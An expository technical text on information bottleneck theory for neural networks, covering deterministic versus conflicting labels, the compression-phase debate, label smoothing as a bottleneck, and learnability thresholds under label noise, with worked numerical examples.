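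Armstrong (2026), in *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck*, derives the same formula by averaging. For any representation T, its behaviour on each input is replaced by its average behaviour over all inputs with the same label. This leaves the label information unchanged and reduces the input information by exactly the amount T used to distinguish inputs within a class. For the scans, the representation "whether the scan is A" becomes one that is "yes" half the time for either disease scan and never for the others. Its label information stays at 0.311 bits, while its input information falls from 0.811 to 0.311 bits. After averaging, T depends on the input only through the label, so the two kinds of information are equal and the rising part of the curve must be the diagonal.

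### Every price selects the same point

The corner causes trouble for anyone who wants to trace the curve by varying β. For any T and any β between 0 and 1,

I(Y;T) − β I(X;T) ≤ (1 − β) I(Y;T) ≤ (1 − β) H(Y)

The first step uses I(Y;T) ≤ I(X;T) and the second uses I(Y;T) ≤ H(Y). Both are equalities when T is an exact copy of the label, so this T is optimal for every β. When β is strictly between 0 and 1, any other optimum must also have I(X;T) = I(Y;T) = H(Y), so it lies at the same corner.

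With the four scans and β = 0.3, the label scores 0.7, the whole scan 0.4 and a half-time copy of the label 0.35. With β = 0.9 the scores are 0.1, −0.8 and 0.05, so the label still has the highest score. At β = 1 every point on the diagonal ties for the highest score, and at β = 0 every point on the flat part does. *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (2019) restates these cases as a theorem. The choice of β hardly matters for someone who wants the corner, which has the most compression possible without losing label information.

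To reach the other points, Kolchinsky and colleagues square the compression term:

I(Y;T) − β I(X;T)²

The best point now satisfies F′(r)/(2r) = β, where F′(r) is the slope of the curve. The slope never increases with r, so F′(r)/(2r) strictly decreases on the rising part of the curve, and no two points there share a value of β. On the diagonal the slope is 1, so the best point is r = 1/(2β) as long as that is below H(Y). For a one-bit label, the best point is at 0.5 bits when β = 1, at 0.25 bits when β = 2, and at the corner for any positive β up to 0.5.

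### Optimal representations can be useless

A representation can lie on the curve without being useful. T_α is optimal all along the diagonal, but it compresses by discarding the input at random, and it predicts the label only because it already contains the label. For example, a diagnostic program that reported the right disease half the time and printed a 0 otherwise would be an optimal solution to the bottleneck problem.

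Kolchinsky and colleagues point out that the two information terms contain no notion of similarity between classes. Compressing ImageNet's classes therefore need not merge border collies with golden retrievers before merging either with teapots. Sensible representations may also lie on the curve, but for each of them some T_α has the same two coordinates, so the objective scores them equally.

They also examined a variant that measures compression by the entropy H(T) instead of I(X;T). This variant rules out the random forgetting, because randomness adds to H(T). But it also makes any grouping of the classes optimal for its size, so a cluster of border collies and teapots does as well as a cluster of dogs if the classes are equally common.

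### Layers of an error-free classifier

A deep network has several hidden layers, T₁ to T_k, each computed from the one before. By the data-processing inequality, later layers can't contain more information about the label or the input than earlier ones. This suggests a trade-off in which early layers predict the label well but compress the input little, while later layers compress it more but lose some information about the label.

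Fano's inequality limits the trade-off. If a classifier with K classes makes its guess from T_k and is wrong with probability P, then

H(Y|T_k) ≤ h(P) + P log(K − 1)

where h(P) = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P). Someone who has the guess needs at most h(P) bits, on average, to find out whether it is right. In the fraction P of cases where it is wrong, they need at most another log(K − 1) bits to identify the right class.

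A classifier with no errors has P = 0, so H(Y|T_k) = 0 and the last layer contains all H(Y) bits about the label. Earlier layers can't contain less than the last layer or more than H(Y), so every layer contains the same amount. Later layers may still discard input information, which moves them left along the flat part of the curve without losing label information. Networks often reach zero error on their training data. With ten equally common classes and an error rate of 1 per cent, the layers' label information can differ by at most 0.11 bits out of 3.32.

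### The experiment on handwritten digits

Kolchinsky and colleagues tested the three results on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits in ten classes. Their network passed each image through two layers of 800 units to a bottleneck of two units, then through another layer of 800 units to predict the digit. They added random noise at the bottleneck so that I(X;T) was finite. For each β they trained 20 networks and kept the one with the best value of the objective.

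The standard objective produced three kinds of solution. At β = 0, T contained all the label information (3.3 bits) and roughly 11.5 bits about the image. As soon as β was above 0, the solution moved to the corner, with one compact cluster of activity for each digit. At β near 0.45, it jumped to a single cluster with no information. In theory this jump happens at β = 1. The researchers attribute the difference to practical details, such as imperfect optimisation and errors in estimating I(X;T). The early jump narrows the range of β that finds the corner, but it doesn't produce any of the missing points in between.

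The squared objective did find intermediate points. It gave ten clusters at β = 0.05, six at 0.2, three at 0.5 and one at 2. These runs also compressed more than the theory predicts. The experiment measured information in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). At β = 0.2, 1/(2β) is 2.5 nats, which is above H(Y) = 2.3 nats, so there should still be ten separate clusters.

The groupings were as arbitrary as the second result suggests. In one run with three clusters, the digits 1 and 7 each had their own cluster and the other eight digits shared the third. Other runs at the same β grouped the digits differently. The network couldn't represent T_α itself, so the experiment shows that useless solutions also arise in a more natural form.

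The networks trained at β = 0 made almost no errors on the training images. Every layer must therefore have contained nearly all the label information, so the layers all fall on the flat part of the curve.

### How much disagreement the results tolerate

Real labels are rarely an exact function of the input, so Kolchinsky and colleagues also proved approximate versions. They compare the actual distribution of inputs and labels with one in which Y = f(X), and let ε be the sum of the absolute differences between the two. If f(X) is the most common label for each input, ε is twice the share of labels that differ from it. For ε up to 0.5 and K classes, define

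γ = −3ε log ε + 5ε log K

All three effects then persist, up to errors of order −ε log ε:

- For β strictly between 0 and 1, the best T lies near the corner. Its label information is at most γ/(1 − β) below H(Y), and its input information is at most γ/(1 − β) below H(Y) or γ/β above it.
- For every limit r, some T_α comes within γ of the curve.
- If a network predicts f(X), the label information in its layers differs by at most −ε log(ε/K).

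The constants in γ are larger than necessary. When the classes are equally common, a tighter bound can replace γ: the right-hand side of Fano's inequality, with the share of dissenting labels as P. This works because the representation T = f(X) retains at most H(Y) bits about the input, and Fano's inequality shows that its information about the label falls short of H(Y) by no more than this bound. The table gives γ and the Fano bound for ten equally common classes, where H(Y) is 3.32 bits.

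| Labels that differ from f(X) | γ in bits | Fano's limit in bits | Fano's limit as a share of H(Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.015 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 0.67 | 0.11 | 3% |
| 4.6% (the CIFAR-10H photographs) | 2.46 | 0.41 | 12% |
| 20% | 8.23 | 1.36 | 41% |

At β = 0.5, the best T can be twice the tabulated amount away from the corner. That gap is 7 per cent of H(Y) when 1 per cent of labels dissent, 25 per cent at the CIFAR-10H rate, and 82 per cent when 20 per cent of labels dissent. So the deterministic picture is a good approximation up to about 1 per cent dissent and a rough one at 5 per cent, but the theorem no longer supports it by 20 per cent.

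ImageNet's training set, as recorded, is well inside the safe range. It has so few exact duplicates that under 0.45 per cent of its labels can differ from the most common label for the same image. Fano's inequality therefore limits H(Y|X) to less than 0.09 bits, while H(Y) is about 10 bits. In the bowel-preparation photographs, nearly 18 per cent of the votes differed from the most common answer. This gives a limit of 0.85 bits, while the entropy of three classes is at most 1.58 bits.

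These are upper limits on the error, and the actual error may be smaller. At the top of the curve, the error is known exactly. No representation can contain more label information than I(X;Y), so the deterministic formula puts the top too high by H(Y|X), which is 0.361 bits for the four scans.

A small amount of noise can also change the curve's shape without moving it far. If every class has a nonzero probability for every input, as under label smoothing, the curve has no straight rising part, and different values of β can select different points. When the noise is slight, those points lie near the corner unless β is very close to 0 or 1.

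### The dispute over a compression phase

The best-known application of the bottleneck to neural networks used deliberately noisy labels. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small networks to sort 4,096 binary patterns into two classes. They divided each neuron's output into 30 intervals and used the counts to calculate I(X;T) and I(Y;T) throughout training. They repeated this with 50 random starting points.

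The researchers saw two phases of training. The layers gained label information during the first few hundred passes through the data, then lost input information over a much longer second phase. The researchers called this loss compression and attributed it to random fluctuations in stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the network using small batches of examples. They believed that compression largely explained why the networks predicted well on new inputs. They also reported that the trained layers lay very close to the bottleneck curve, each at a different value of β.

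That last finding could not have come from a task with one label per input, where every β between 0 and 1 leads to the same corner. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby had made the labels random near the boundary between the classes. They explained that for a deterministic rule, perfect prediction requires H(Y) of information about the input whether the rule is simple or complicated, so this quantity doesn't measure how hard the rule is to learn.

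However, they added very little noise. I(X;Y) was about 0.99 bits and H(Y) about 1 bit, so H(Y|X) was about 0.01 bits. An input whose less likely label has probability d has a label entropy of at least 2d bits, so at most about 0.5 per cent of labels can differ from the more likely one. If a network predicts as well as these labels allow, Fano's inequality implies that its layers differ by less than 0.05 bits in their information about the label. Any larger difference must come from the network's own errors.

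Kolchinsky and colleagues' proofs don't settle whether a compression phase exists, because layers can lose input information along the flat part of the curve. The main challenge to the claim that it exists came from Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*. They reproduced the original result and then changed the activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's total input into its output. The original networks used tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. When they used ReLU, which outputs 0 for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, the compression disappeared from the hidden layers. They found the same contrast in larger networks trained on MNIST, where they used a different method to estimate information.

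Saxe and colleagues explained the contrast with a model that has a single hidden neuron. Training tends to increase a network's weights, the numbers that multiply its inputs. As the weight grows, a tanh neuron gives outputs near −1 or 1 for almost every input, so nearly all the outputs fall into the two end intervals and the measured information drops to about 1 bit. A ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit, so its positive outputs keep spreading over more intervals.

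On this account, the compression comes mostly from the intervals, which are part of the measurement, not the network. Without them, I(X;T) is typically infinite for a network with continuous inputs and no internal noise. In the 2017 task, which had a finite number of patterns, I(X;T) would stay at 12 bits as long as no two patterns produced exactly the same activity.

Saxe and colleagues also tested the proposed cause and effect of compression. Networks trained on all the data at once, without the fluctuations of small batches, compressed about as much as networks trained on small batches. Some networks predicted well on new inputs without ever compressing, and others compressed but predicted badly. When some inputs were irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers did lose information about them, but during fitting rather than in a later phase.

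The results of later measurements depend heavily on the method. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) adjusted the intervals to each network's activity and found compression even with activation functions that don't level off, though only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) avoided the problem of infinite information by rounding the activity inside the network itself, and found no compression in the hidden layers of ReLU networks. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites an analysis of VGG16, a larger image network, that found both phases. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) redefines the bottleneck in terms of synergy, the extra predictive power of inputs taken together, and reports clear compression phases where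 the standard version shows none, which supports the redefined quantity more than the original claim.

Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, argue that many of these measurements were unreliable because they used too few samples. They trained 375 networks whose measured neurons output only 0 or 1, so that I(X;T) is finite and equals the entropy of the activity patterns. Even then, 10,000 samples are enough only for a layer of up to about ten neurons. In a wider layer, almost every sample can produce its own pattern. The plug-in estimate, which treats observed frequencies as true probabilities, then approaches log₂ of the number of samples regardless of the true value. They calculate that an eight-neuron layer rounded to 8 bits, as in the 2021 study, would need about 10³⁵ samples.

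In the layers that could be measured reliably, information about the input ended at least 25 per cent below its peak in most experiments. One MNIST network finished with only slightly more than log₂ 10 bits, which suggests that its last hidden layer had mostly collapsed to one pattern per digit, close to the corner of the deterministic curve. But in the plotted examples, the peak came on the first pass through the data, so these networks did not follow the original sequence of fitting and then compression.

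Compression also wasn't reliably associated with accuracy. Nothnagel and Geiger compared the input information left in a layer at the end of training with accuracy on held-out data, for 19 combinations of dataset, architecture and layer. Keeping more information was associated with higher accuracy in 12 combinations and lower accuracy in 4, with no clear relation in the other 3. Two of the 12 had too few samples by the researchers' own standard. One explanation they offer is that a layer can lose input information either by dropping irrelevant detail or by failing to learn the task.

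Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, found a similar ambiguity in about 500 larger models, including transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They added noise in ways that keep the input information I(X;T) finite, then compared I(X;T) with how tightly each class clustered in the hidden layer. Low input information did not reliably mean tight clusters, and some training settings reversed the relation between the two. They explained this with a simplified model, in which input information falls when the inputs of a class move closer together, but also when noise blurs everything. The second case resembles T_α, which has low input information because it discards information at random, without organising the inputs.

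## The information bottleneck when labels conflict

When doctors disagree about a scan, even someone who has the whole scan can't be sure what a particular doctor said. The bottleneck curve then levels off at I(X;Y) instead of H(Y), which is 0.639 bits instead of 1 for the four scans. Compression can also make predictions worse, because the doctors' votes may be split differently on two scans with the same majority diagnosis.

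### What the second bit buys

If T records only the majority diagnosis, it groups scan A with B and scan C with D, and so contains 1 bit about the scan. Nine of the ten votes on A and B are for disease, and nine of the ten on C and D are against. Knowing T therefore leaves h(0.9) = 0.469 bits of uncertainty about a vote, where h is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome, so T contains 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the vote. If T instead keeps all four scans separate, it contains 2 bits about the scan and 0.639 bits about the vote.

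| What T records | I(X;T) in bits | I(Y;T) with majority labels | I(Y;T) with individual votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The majority diagnosis | 1 | 1 | 0.531 |
| The majority diagnosis, and whether a "disease" scan is A or B | 1.5 | 1 | 0.585 |
| The scan itself | 2 | 1 | 0.639 |

The second bit adds 0.108 bits of information about the label when the labels are individual votes, but none when they are majority labels. *The Dual Information Bottleneck* (2020) gives a general rule for the information lost without that bit, which equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each input's label distribution and the one T implies for it. With only one bit, T implies a 0.9 chance of disease for both A and B. The divergence is log₂(1/0.9) = 0.152 bits for A, where the true chance is 1, and 0.064 bits for B, where it is 0.8. C and D mirror these values, so the average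 is 0.108 bits.

Measuring accuracy would not reveal this loss. The best guess about a vote is the majority diagnosis, which is right 90 per cent of the time whether or not one can tell A from B. The missing 0.108 bits are information about how confident to be in that guess.

The two middle rows are achievable but not proven optimal. The rows for keeping nothing and keeping the whole scan are certainly on the bottleneck curve, since 0.639 bits is the ceiling and reaching it requires separating all four scans, whose vote shares all differ. The 1.5-bit row is below the curve, because another T gives more information about the vote with slightly less about the scan. When the input is scan A or D, this T identifies the scan exactly 70 per cent of the time, and in all other cases it gives only the majority diagnosis. It contains 1.493 bits about the scan and 0.597 bits about the vote. It does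 better because it uses the extra information to identify the scans whose votes are certain.

With one label per input, the curve rises along the diagonal, where every bit about the input is also a bit about the label. An identity shows why conflicting labels rule this out:

I(X;T) = I(Y;T) + I(X;T|Y)

The last term is the information T gives about the scan once the vote is known. It is zero only if T has the same distribution for all scans that can receive the same vote. Scans A, B and C can all receive "disease", and B, C and D can all receive "no disease". Because B and C are in both groups, T would need the same distribution for all four scans, and would then contain no information about which scan it came from. So every useful representation of these scans contains some input information that doesn't help predict the vote.

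### A price that makes a difference

If every label has positive probability for every input, the rising part of the curve is strictly concave. It has no straight segments, so each value of β has a single best point. Kolchinsky and colleagues credit this result to *An Information Theoretic Tradeoff Between Complexity and Accuracy* (Gilad-Bachrach, Navot and Tishby, 2003).

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and vote counts often fail to meet it. The four scans fail because the doctors are unanimous about A and D. The CIFAR-10H photographs fail because each has about 51 votes and 4.6 per cent of votes dissent, which gives two or three dissenting votes per photograph on average, too few to cover the nine other classes. The true label distributions might still be positive everywhere, since a class that received no votes from 51 annotators could receive one from the next.

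Even without the condition, the price matters for the four scans. The scores below are I(Y;T) − β I(X;T), computed from individual votes.

| Price β | Nothing | Majority diagnosis | The scan itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.481 | **0.539** |
| 0.3 | 0 | **0.231** | 0.039 |
| 0.6 | **0** | −0.069 | −0.561 |

Among these three representations, the whole scan is best when the penalty per bit kept is below 0.108, the majority diagnosis is best between 0.108 and 0.531, and keeping nothing is best above 0.531. With majority labels, the majority diagnosis would be best at every penalty between 0 and 1.

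When labels conflict, the layers of a network can also contain different amounts of information about the label, even if the network predicts as accurately as possible. An early layer could distinguish all four scans and contain 0.639 bits about the vote, while a later layer kept only the majority diagnosis and 0.531 bits. Both would support 90 per cent accuracy, the best possible on these votes. If the labels are consistent and the network makes no errors, its layers can't differ in this way.

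### Label smoothing as a bottleneck

Label smoothing, a common training technique, replaces each hard label with a mixture of that label and a fixed distribution, usually the uniform one. With a uniform distribution over K classes and smoothing strength α, the recorded class gets a target of 1 − α + α/K and every other class gets α/K. For ten classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01. Developers have used label smoothing in leading systems for image recognition, speech recognition and translation.

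Kudo argues that label smoothing is a practical form of the information bottleneck. The argument starts from the variational information bottleneck, which Alemi and colleagues introduced in 2016 to make the bottleneck objective usable in neural networks. The mutual information terms are hard to compute for a large network, so the method replaces them with bounds. For an input x with recorded label y, it minimises

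−E[log q(y|T)] + β D(p(T|x) ‖ r)

Here the network draws T at random from p(T|x), and q is a classifier that predicts the label from T. r is a fixed reference distribution, E is an average over T, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Lowering the first term raises a lower bound on the label information. The second term, averaged over the inputs, is an upper bound on I(X;T), because T carries little information about the input when p(T|x) is close to r for every x.

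Kudo then makes T a single class, drawn from the probabilities that the model outputs, and lets the classifier simply repeat T as its prediction. Three training losses now look much alike:

- Label smoothing: −(1 − α) log p(T=y|x) + α D(r ‖ p(T|x))
- Confidence penalty: −log p(T=y|x) + β D(p(T|x) ‖ r)
- Variational bottleneck: −E[log q(y|T)] + β D(p(T|x) ‖ r)

The confidence penalty, an older technique, discourages a model from putting nearly all its probability on one class. Reversing the direction of the divergence in label smoothing gives the confidence penalty, apart from constants and the weights on the terms. Moving the logarithm inside the average then gives the variational bottleneck. In each loss, one term favours the recorded label and the other pulls the output towards r.

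The resemblance is limited. A classifier that repeats T gives every other class probability 0, so the variational loss is infinite whenever T can differ from the recorded label, while the smoothing loss stays finite. Kudo presents the correspondence as a way to interpret label smoothing, and the more substantial result is about the solutions.

That result depends on the consistent-label assumption, which can fail when several doctors diagnose the same subject. It also requires a model flexible enough to output any probabilities for each distinct training input, independently of the other inputs. Under both assumptions, label smoothing traces the whole rising part of the bottleneck curve as α goes from 0 to 1.

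Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's output equals the target, and a flexible model can match every target. The target depends on the input only through its label, so I(X;T) = I(Y;T), as in the proof for the deterministic curve. This common value changes continuously from H(Y) at α = 0, where the output is always the recorded label, to 0 at α = 1, where every input has the same target. The solutions therefore cover the diagonal.

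For the four scans with majority labels and α = 0.1, the output matches the majority diagnosis with probability 0.95. Both kinds of information are then 1 − h(0.05) = 0.714 bits.

Kudo checked the result by training networks on CIFAR-10 and on Flowers-102, which contains photographs of 102 kinds of flower, with α from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. Because T is a single class, Kudo could calculate its information exactly instead of estimating it. All the trained models fell on the curve for the training data, and the models trained without smoothing fell at the corner. This confirms that ordinary networks are flexible enough to match their training targets, but it does not test how well they predict new images.

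The result is weaker than it first appears, because the ideal smoothed output is very similar to the trivial solutions that Kudo suggests label smoothing avoids. Those solutions, found by Kolchinsky and colleagues, copy the label with some probability and otherwise output 0. The ideal smoothed output copies the label with probability 1 − α and otherwise picks a class at random. Kudo replies that smoothing has a good practical record, which is true but does not follow from the theorem.

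The theorem also depends on treating the output as one randomly drawn class, whereas users normally get the full list of probabilities. At the optimum, each class has a different list for any α below 1, so the list still identifies the recorded label exactly. If the output is taken to be this list, it stays at the corner, and smoothing compresses nothing until α reaches 1.

Evidence of compression inside the network has to come from experiments. Kudo trained models on CIFAR-10 images with a random handwritten digit pasted over each one, then trained new classifiers to read the digit from the last hidden layer. These classifiers did worse when the original model had been trained with smoothing, so that layer contained less usable information about the irrelevant digit. Accuracy on the CIFAR-10 classes did not improve noticeably.

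In another test, each image contained a whole digit and 12 cropped pieces of the same digit. Maps of the regions that influenced the prediction showed that a model trained with smoothing (α = 0.1) relied on the whole digit, while one trained without smoothing also relied on the pieces. For the digit 1, however, the smoothed model relied on the entire image, since a straight stroke could equally be a piece of a 7. The two models were almost equally accurate, at 98.05 and 97.99 per cent. Kudo acknowledges that a model could compress its output while keeping redundant detail in its inner layers, so the theorem does not explain these findings. Kudo also does not claim that smoothing beats other bottleneck methods, and cites a case in which the variational bottleneck predicted new data better.

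### Smoothing labels that already conflict

Kudo also tested the excluded case, using the votes in CIFAR-10H as training data. Without a neural network, Kudo set up a table with a row for each of the 10,000 photographs and a column for each of the ten classes, where each entry was the probability that T takes that class for that photograph. An optimiser adjusted the table to maximise I(Y;T) − β I(X;T) for values of β from 0 to 1. Some of the resulting tables contained more label information, for the same input information, than any solution that uniform smoothing can reach.

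This shows that smoothing is not always optimal, but it doesn't provide a better training method. The optimiser fitted the table to one set of photographs, so the table can't be used to make predictions for new ones. Kudo's explanation is that uniform smoothing ignores similarities between classes, since it moves as much probability from "cat" to "truck" as to "dog". That is plausible for ten classes, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same failure occurs with two.

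A flexible model trained without smoothing on all twenty votes for the four scans minimizes cross-entropy by outputting each diagnosis at its vote share. Its probability of "disease" is therefore 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0 for scans A, B, C and D. If we draw a class T from the model's output, T is "disease" half the time over the four scans, so its entropy is 1 bit. Given the scan, the entropy of T is 0 for A and D and 0.722 bits for B and C, which averages 0.361 bits. T therefore contains 1 − 0.361 = 0.639 bits of information about the scan.

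T and a doctor's vote are now two independent draws from the same vote share. They always agree on A and D, and they agree on B and C with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Their average probability of agreement is 0.84, so T contains 1 − h(0.84) = 0.366 bits about the vote.

T could instead equal the majority diagnosis with probability 0.968 on the unanimous scans and 0.885 on the split ones. Its entropy is then 0.204 bits given A or D and 0.515 bits given B or C, so it carries 0.640 bits about the scan. It matches a doctor's vote with probability 0.968 on A and D, and 0.885 × 0.8 + 0.115 × 0.2 = 0.731 on B and C. These average 0.8495, so T carries 1 − h(0.8495) = 0.389 bits about the vote. That is 0.023 bits more than the vote shares give, for almost the same input information. Lowering 0.885 to 0.884 would bring the input information slightly below that of the vote shares and still give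 0.388 bits about the vote.

These probabilities come from a condition that Tishby, Pereira and Bialek derived for optimal representations:

p(t|x) ∝ p(t) exp(−D(x,t)/β)

D(x,t) is the divergence, in nats, between the label distribution for input x and the one that t implies. An input is therefore more likely to produce a t that describes its votes well, and a lower weight on compression strengthens that preference. At a weight of about 0.51, the condition gives 0.968 and 0.885. The condition doesn't rule out a better solution, so this point too is achievable but not proven optimal.

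The vote shares waste input information in two ways. With them, T always matches the label on unanimous scans, and removing the last of the uncertainty takes a lot of input information. T also differs from the majority label on a fifth of the draws for a split scan, which is more often than the condition requires. Smoothing addresses only the first problem, because it moves every probability towards one half and so can't raise 0.8 to 0.885.

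| How T reports the majority diagnosis | Probability on A and D | Probability on B and C | I(X;T) in bits | I(Y;T) in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At its vote share (no smoothing) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.639 | 0.366 |
| Alternative | 0.968 | 0.885 | 0.640 | 0.389 |
| With smoothing, α = 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.468 | 0.290 |
| Alternative | 0.924 | 0.818 | 0.464 | 0.293 |

In this example, smoothing with α = 0.1 reduces the gap in label information between the output and the best known alternative from 0.023 bits to about 0.003 bits, though the smoothed output also contains less information about the vote.

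A doctor who sees the probabilities 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0 can tell all four scans apart and has the full 0.639 bits about a vote. The majority diagnosis alone provides 0.531 bits, and a class drawn from the vote shares provides 0.366. This last figure is lower because the draw reduces each list of probabilities to one random class, so it does not show that training on the votes makes a worse model.

### When the price prevents learning

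Conflicting labels also lower the compression penalty at which a bottleneck model stops learning anything. Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, using MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1. They flipped each label with probability 0.2, trained variational bottleneck models on the resulting noisy labels, and measured accuracy on the true ones.

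They put the coefficient, here called b, on the label term and minimised I(X;T) − b I(Y;T). The penalty weight on input information is then β = 1/b, which is small when b is large.

When b was below 3.25, the models learned nothing and did no better than random guessing. Above 3.25, their accuracy rose sharply. In terms of β, learning failed above 1/3.25 = 0.308. With consistent labels, learning should in theory be possible at any β below 1.

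The reason is the slope of the curve at the origin. The first bits about the input are the most valuable, because the slope never increases. If even they cost more than the label information they bring, the best representation is a constant one. For symmetric flips the slope follows from a formula that Wu and colleagues derived for random label noise. If the true classes don't overlap, learning is possible when b exceeds

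(1/p(y\*) − 1) / (Σ p(y|y\*)²/p(y) − 1)

for at least one true class y\*. The sum runs over the recorded labels y. With two equally common classes and flip rate e, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 2(1 − e)² + 2e² − 1 = (1 − 2e)². The threshold is therefore

b = 1/(1 − 2e)²

or β = (1 − 2e)². For e = 0.2, that is b = 2.78 and β = 0.36.

The MNIST models thus needed a higher b than the formula requires, and they learned nothing when 1/b was between 0.308 and 0.36, even though learning was possible there. Limited capacity is one likely reason. When Wu and colleagues compared encoders with 128 and 512 units per hidden layer, the smaller ones needed a higher b. Failing to separate the classes well has much the same effect on a network as noisier labels.

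The formula did better on simpler data, where the inputs were points in two clouds that barely overlapped. The researchers flipped the labels at 24 rates and recorded when the models began to retain information about the input.

| Labels flipped | Predicted b | Observed b | Predicted price β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.09 | 1.06 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 1.56 | 1.52 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 2.78 | 2.74 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 6.25 | 6.34 | 0.16 |
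| 40% | 25.00 | 24.66 | 0.04 |
| 48% | 625 | 599 | 0.0016 |

As the flip rate rises, the largest weight on input information that still allows learning falls faster than the accuracy of the labels. At a flip rate of 40 per cent, most labels are still correct, but a bottleneck model can learn only if the weight on input information is less than a twenty-fifth of the weight on label information. A value of β taken from work on clean labels could easily produce a model that learns nothing.

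Wu and colleagues put I(X;Y) at about 0.5 bits in their MNIST example, but two roughly equal classes with a fifth of the labels flipped give 1 − h(0.2) = 0.278 bits. The correction doesn't affect the threshold, which depends on the slope at the origin and not on the value of I(X;Y).

Their more general condition also covers inputs with different amounts of disagreement. For two classes, it guarantees that learning is possible when the weight on information kept about the input is below the variance of the vote share across inputs, divided by p(1 − p), where p is the overall share of one class. The four vote shares differ from their mean of 0.5 by 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, so the variance is 0.17 and the limit is 0.17/0.25 = 0.68. At a weight of 0.6, the exact majority diagnosis scores below zero, but the noisy report of it scores 0.389 − 0.6 × 0.640 = 0.005, just better than recording nothing.

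Which classes annotators confuse can matter more than how often they confuse them. Wu and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 an average of 20 per cent label noise, mostly between similar classes such as cats and dogs, or cars and trucks. They predicted a threshold of b = 1.0483, and the lowest b at which a model did better than chance was 1.048. The formula would have given 1.65 if the same amount of noise had been spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. In their table of confusions, fewer than 1 per cent of the labels mistook a vehicle for an animal or an animal for a vehicle, so a model could learn to distinguish the two groups from nearly clean labels.

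According to Wu and colleagues, the threshold depends on the largest group of inputs that are typical, have confident labels and belong to a class that is rare elsewhere. On the full set of MNIST digits, their method identified the easily recognised 1s as the first to be learned. Learning may then proceed in stages. *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (Wu and Fischer, 2020) reports further thresholds as b increases, with a model beginning to learn new classes at each one. Wu and Fischer predicted these thresholds for MNIST and the most prominent ones for CIFAR-10.

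The close match on CIFAR-10 depended partly on the training procedure. With this architecture, models that started at their final value of b learned nothing unless b was above 2.5. The researchers therefore started all 73 models at b = 100 and lowered b gradually. The threshold indicates where a useful solution exists, but ordinary training may fail to find that solution.

A threshold above b = 1 could in principle reveal conflicting labels, even in a dataset without repeated inputs. Wu and colleagues suggest this inference, but add that a model with too little capacity also raises the threshold. A model with too much capacity can hide the noise. If each image keeps one flipped label throughout training, the recorded labels are still a function of the image, so a network that could memorise all of them would follow the deterministic curve, whose threshold is 1. In the CIFAR-10 experiment,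 the researchers added fresh noise during training, so the same image could receive different labels on different passes.

The threshold doesn't account for every failure of bottleneck training on noisy labels. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?*, compared an ordinary image network with a variational bottleneck at β = 0.01 on CIFAR-10. With 40 per cent of labels flipped in a class-dependent way, accuracy was 77.8 per cent for the ordinary network and 73.8 per cent for the bottleneck. With half the labels flipped evenly across classes, the figures were 79.4 per cent and 10.0 per cent, the latter being chance for ten classes. The formula allows learning with such labels at values of β up to about 0.2, so the size of β alone can't explain the collapse. A bottleneck model for networks of linked documents failed differently. With 40 per cent noise,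 its accuracy reached 69.5 per cent after 20 passes through the data, then fell to 55.1 per cent by the hundredth.

Huang and colleagues attribute such failures to the label term, which rewards the representation for fitting wrong labels. That explains the slow decline better than the collapse to chance. To fix the problem, they divide the representation into a part for clean labels and a part for noisy ones, using the examples on which the model's predictions look most and least reliable. This assumes that each input has a clean label to recover. For example, assigning the lone dissenting label for scan B to the noisy part means assuming that the label is a mistake.

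## How much a noisy label tells a learner, and what the network memorises

A training example with a wrong label can still be useful. Information theory can treat labelling as a noisy channel that takes in the correct class and outputs the recorded label. The mutual information between the two measures how much the recorded label reveals about the correct class. This assumes that every example has a correct class, so it fits mislabelled digits better than contested diagnoses.

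### What a bad label is worth

In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) tested how far a network can outperform the labels it learns from. They changed each MNIST label, with a fixed probability, to one of the nine wrong digits. They did this once, before training, so the network couldn't average out the errors by seeing several labels for the same image. A small network trained on 50,000 correctly labelled images got 1.01 per cent of the test images wrong. Its test error was 2.29 per cent when half the training labels were wrong, and only 8.23 per cent when 80 per cent were wrong.

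A network can still learn the correct digits from noisy labels because the errors are spread evenly. At 80 per cent noise, an image of a 3 has the label "3" with probability 0.2 and each other label with probability 0.8/9 ≈ 0.089. Among many similar images, the correct label is still the most common.

The information in such a label is easy to calculate. Ten equally common digits give the label an entropy of ln 10 = 2.303 nats. Someone who knows the true digit is still uncertain about the recorded label by

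−0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.8 ln(0.8/9) = 2.258 nats

The difference, 0.044 nats, is how much information the noisy label carries about the digit, whereas a correct label carries all 2.3 nats. If information were all that mattered, 60,000 noisy labels would be as useful as 60,000 × 0.044/2.3, or about 1,150, clean ones. Guan and colleagues needed about 1,000 clean labels to get similar results.

The match is good for such a simple rule, but the rule is empirical, not a theorem. For example, it doesn't account for the images, even though 60,000 noisy labels come with sixty times as many images as 1,000 clean ones.

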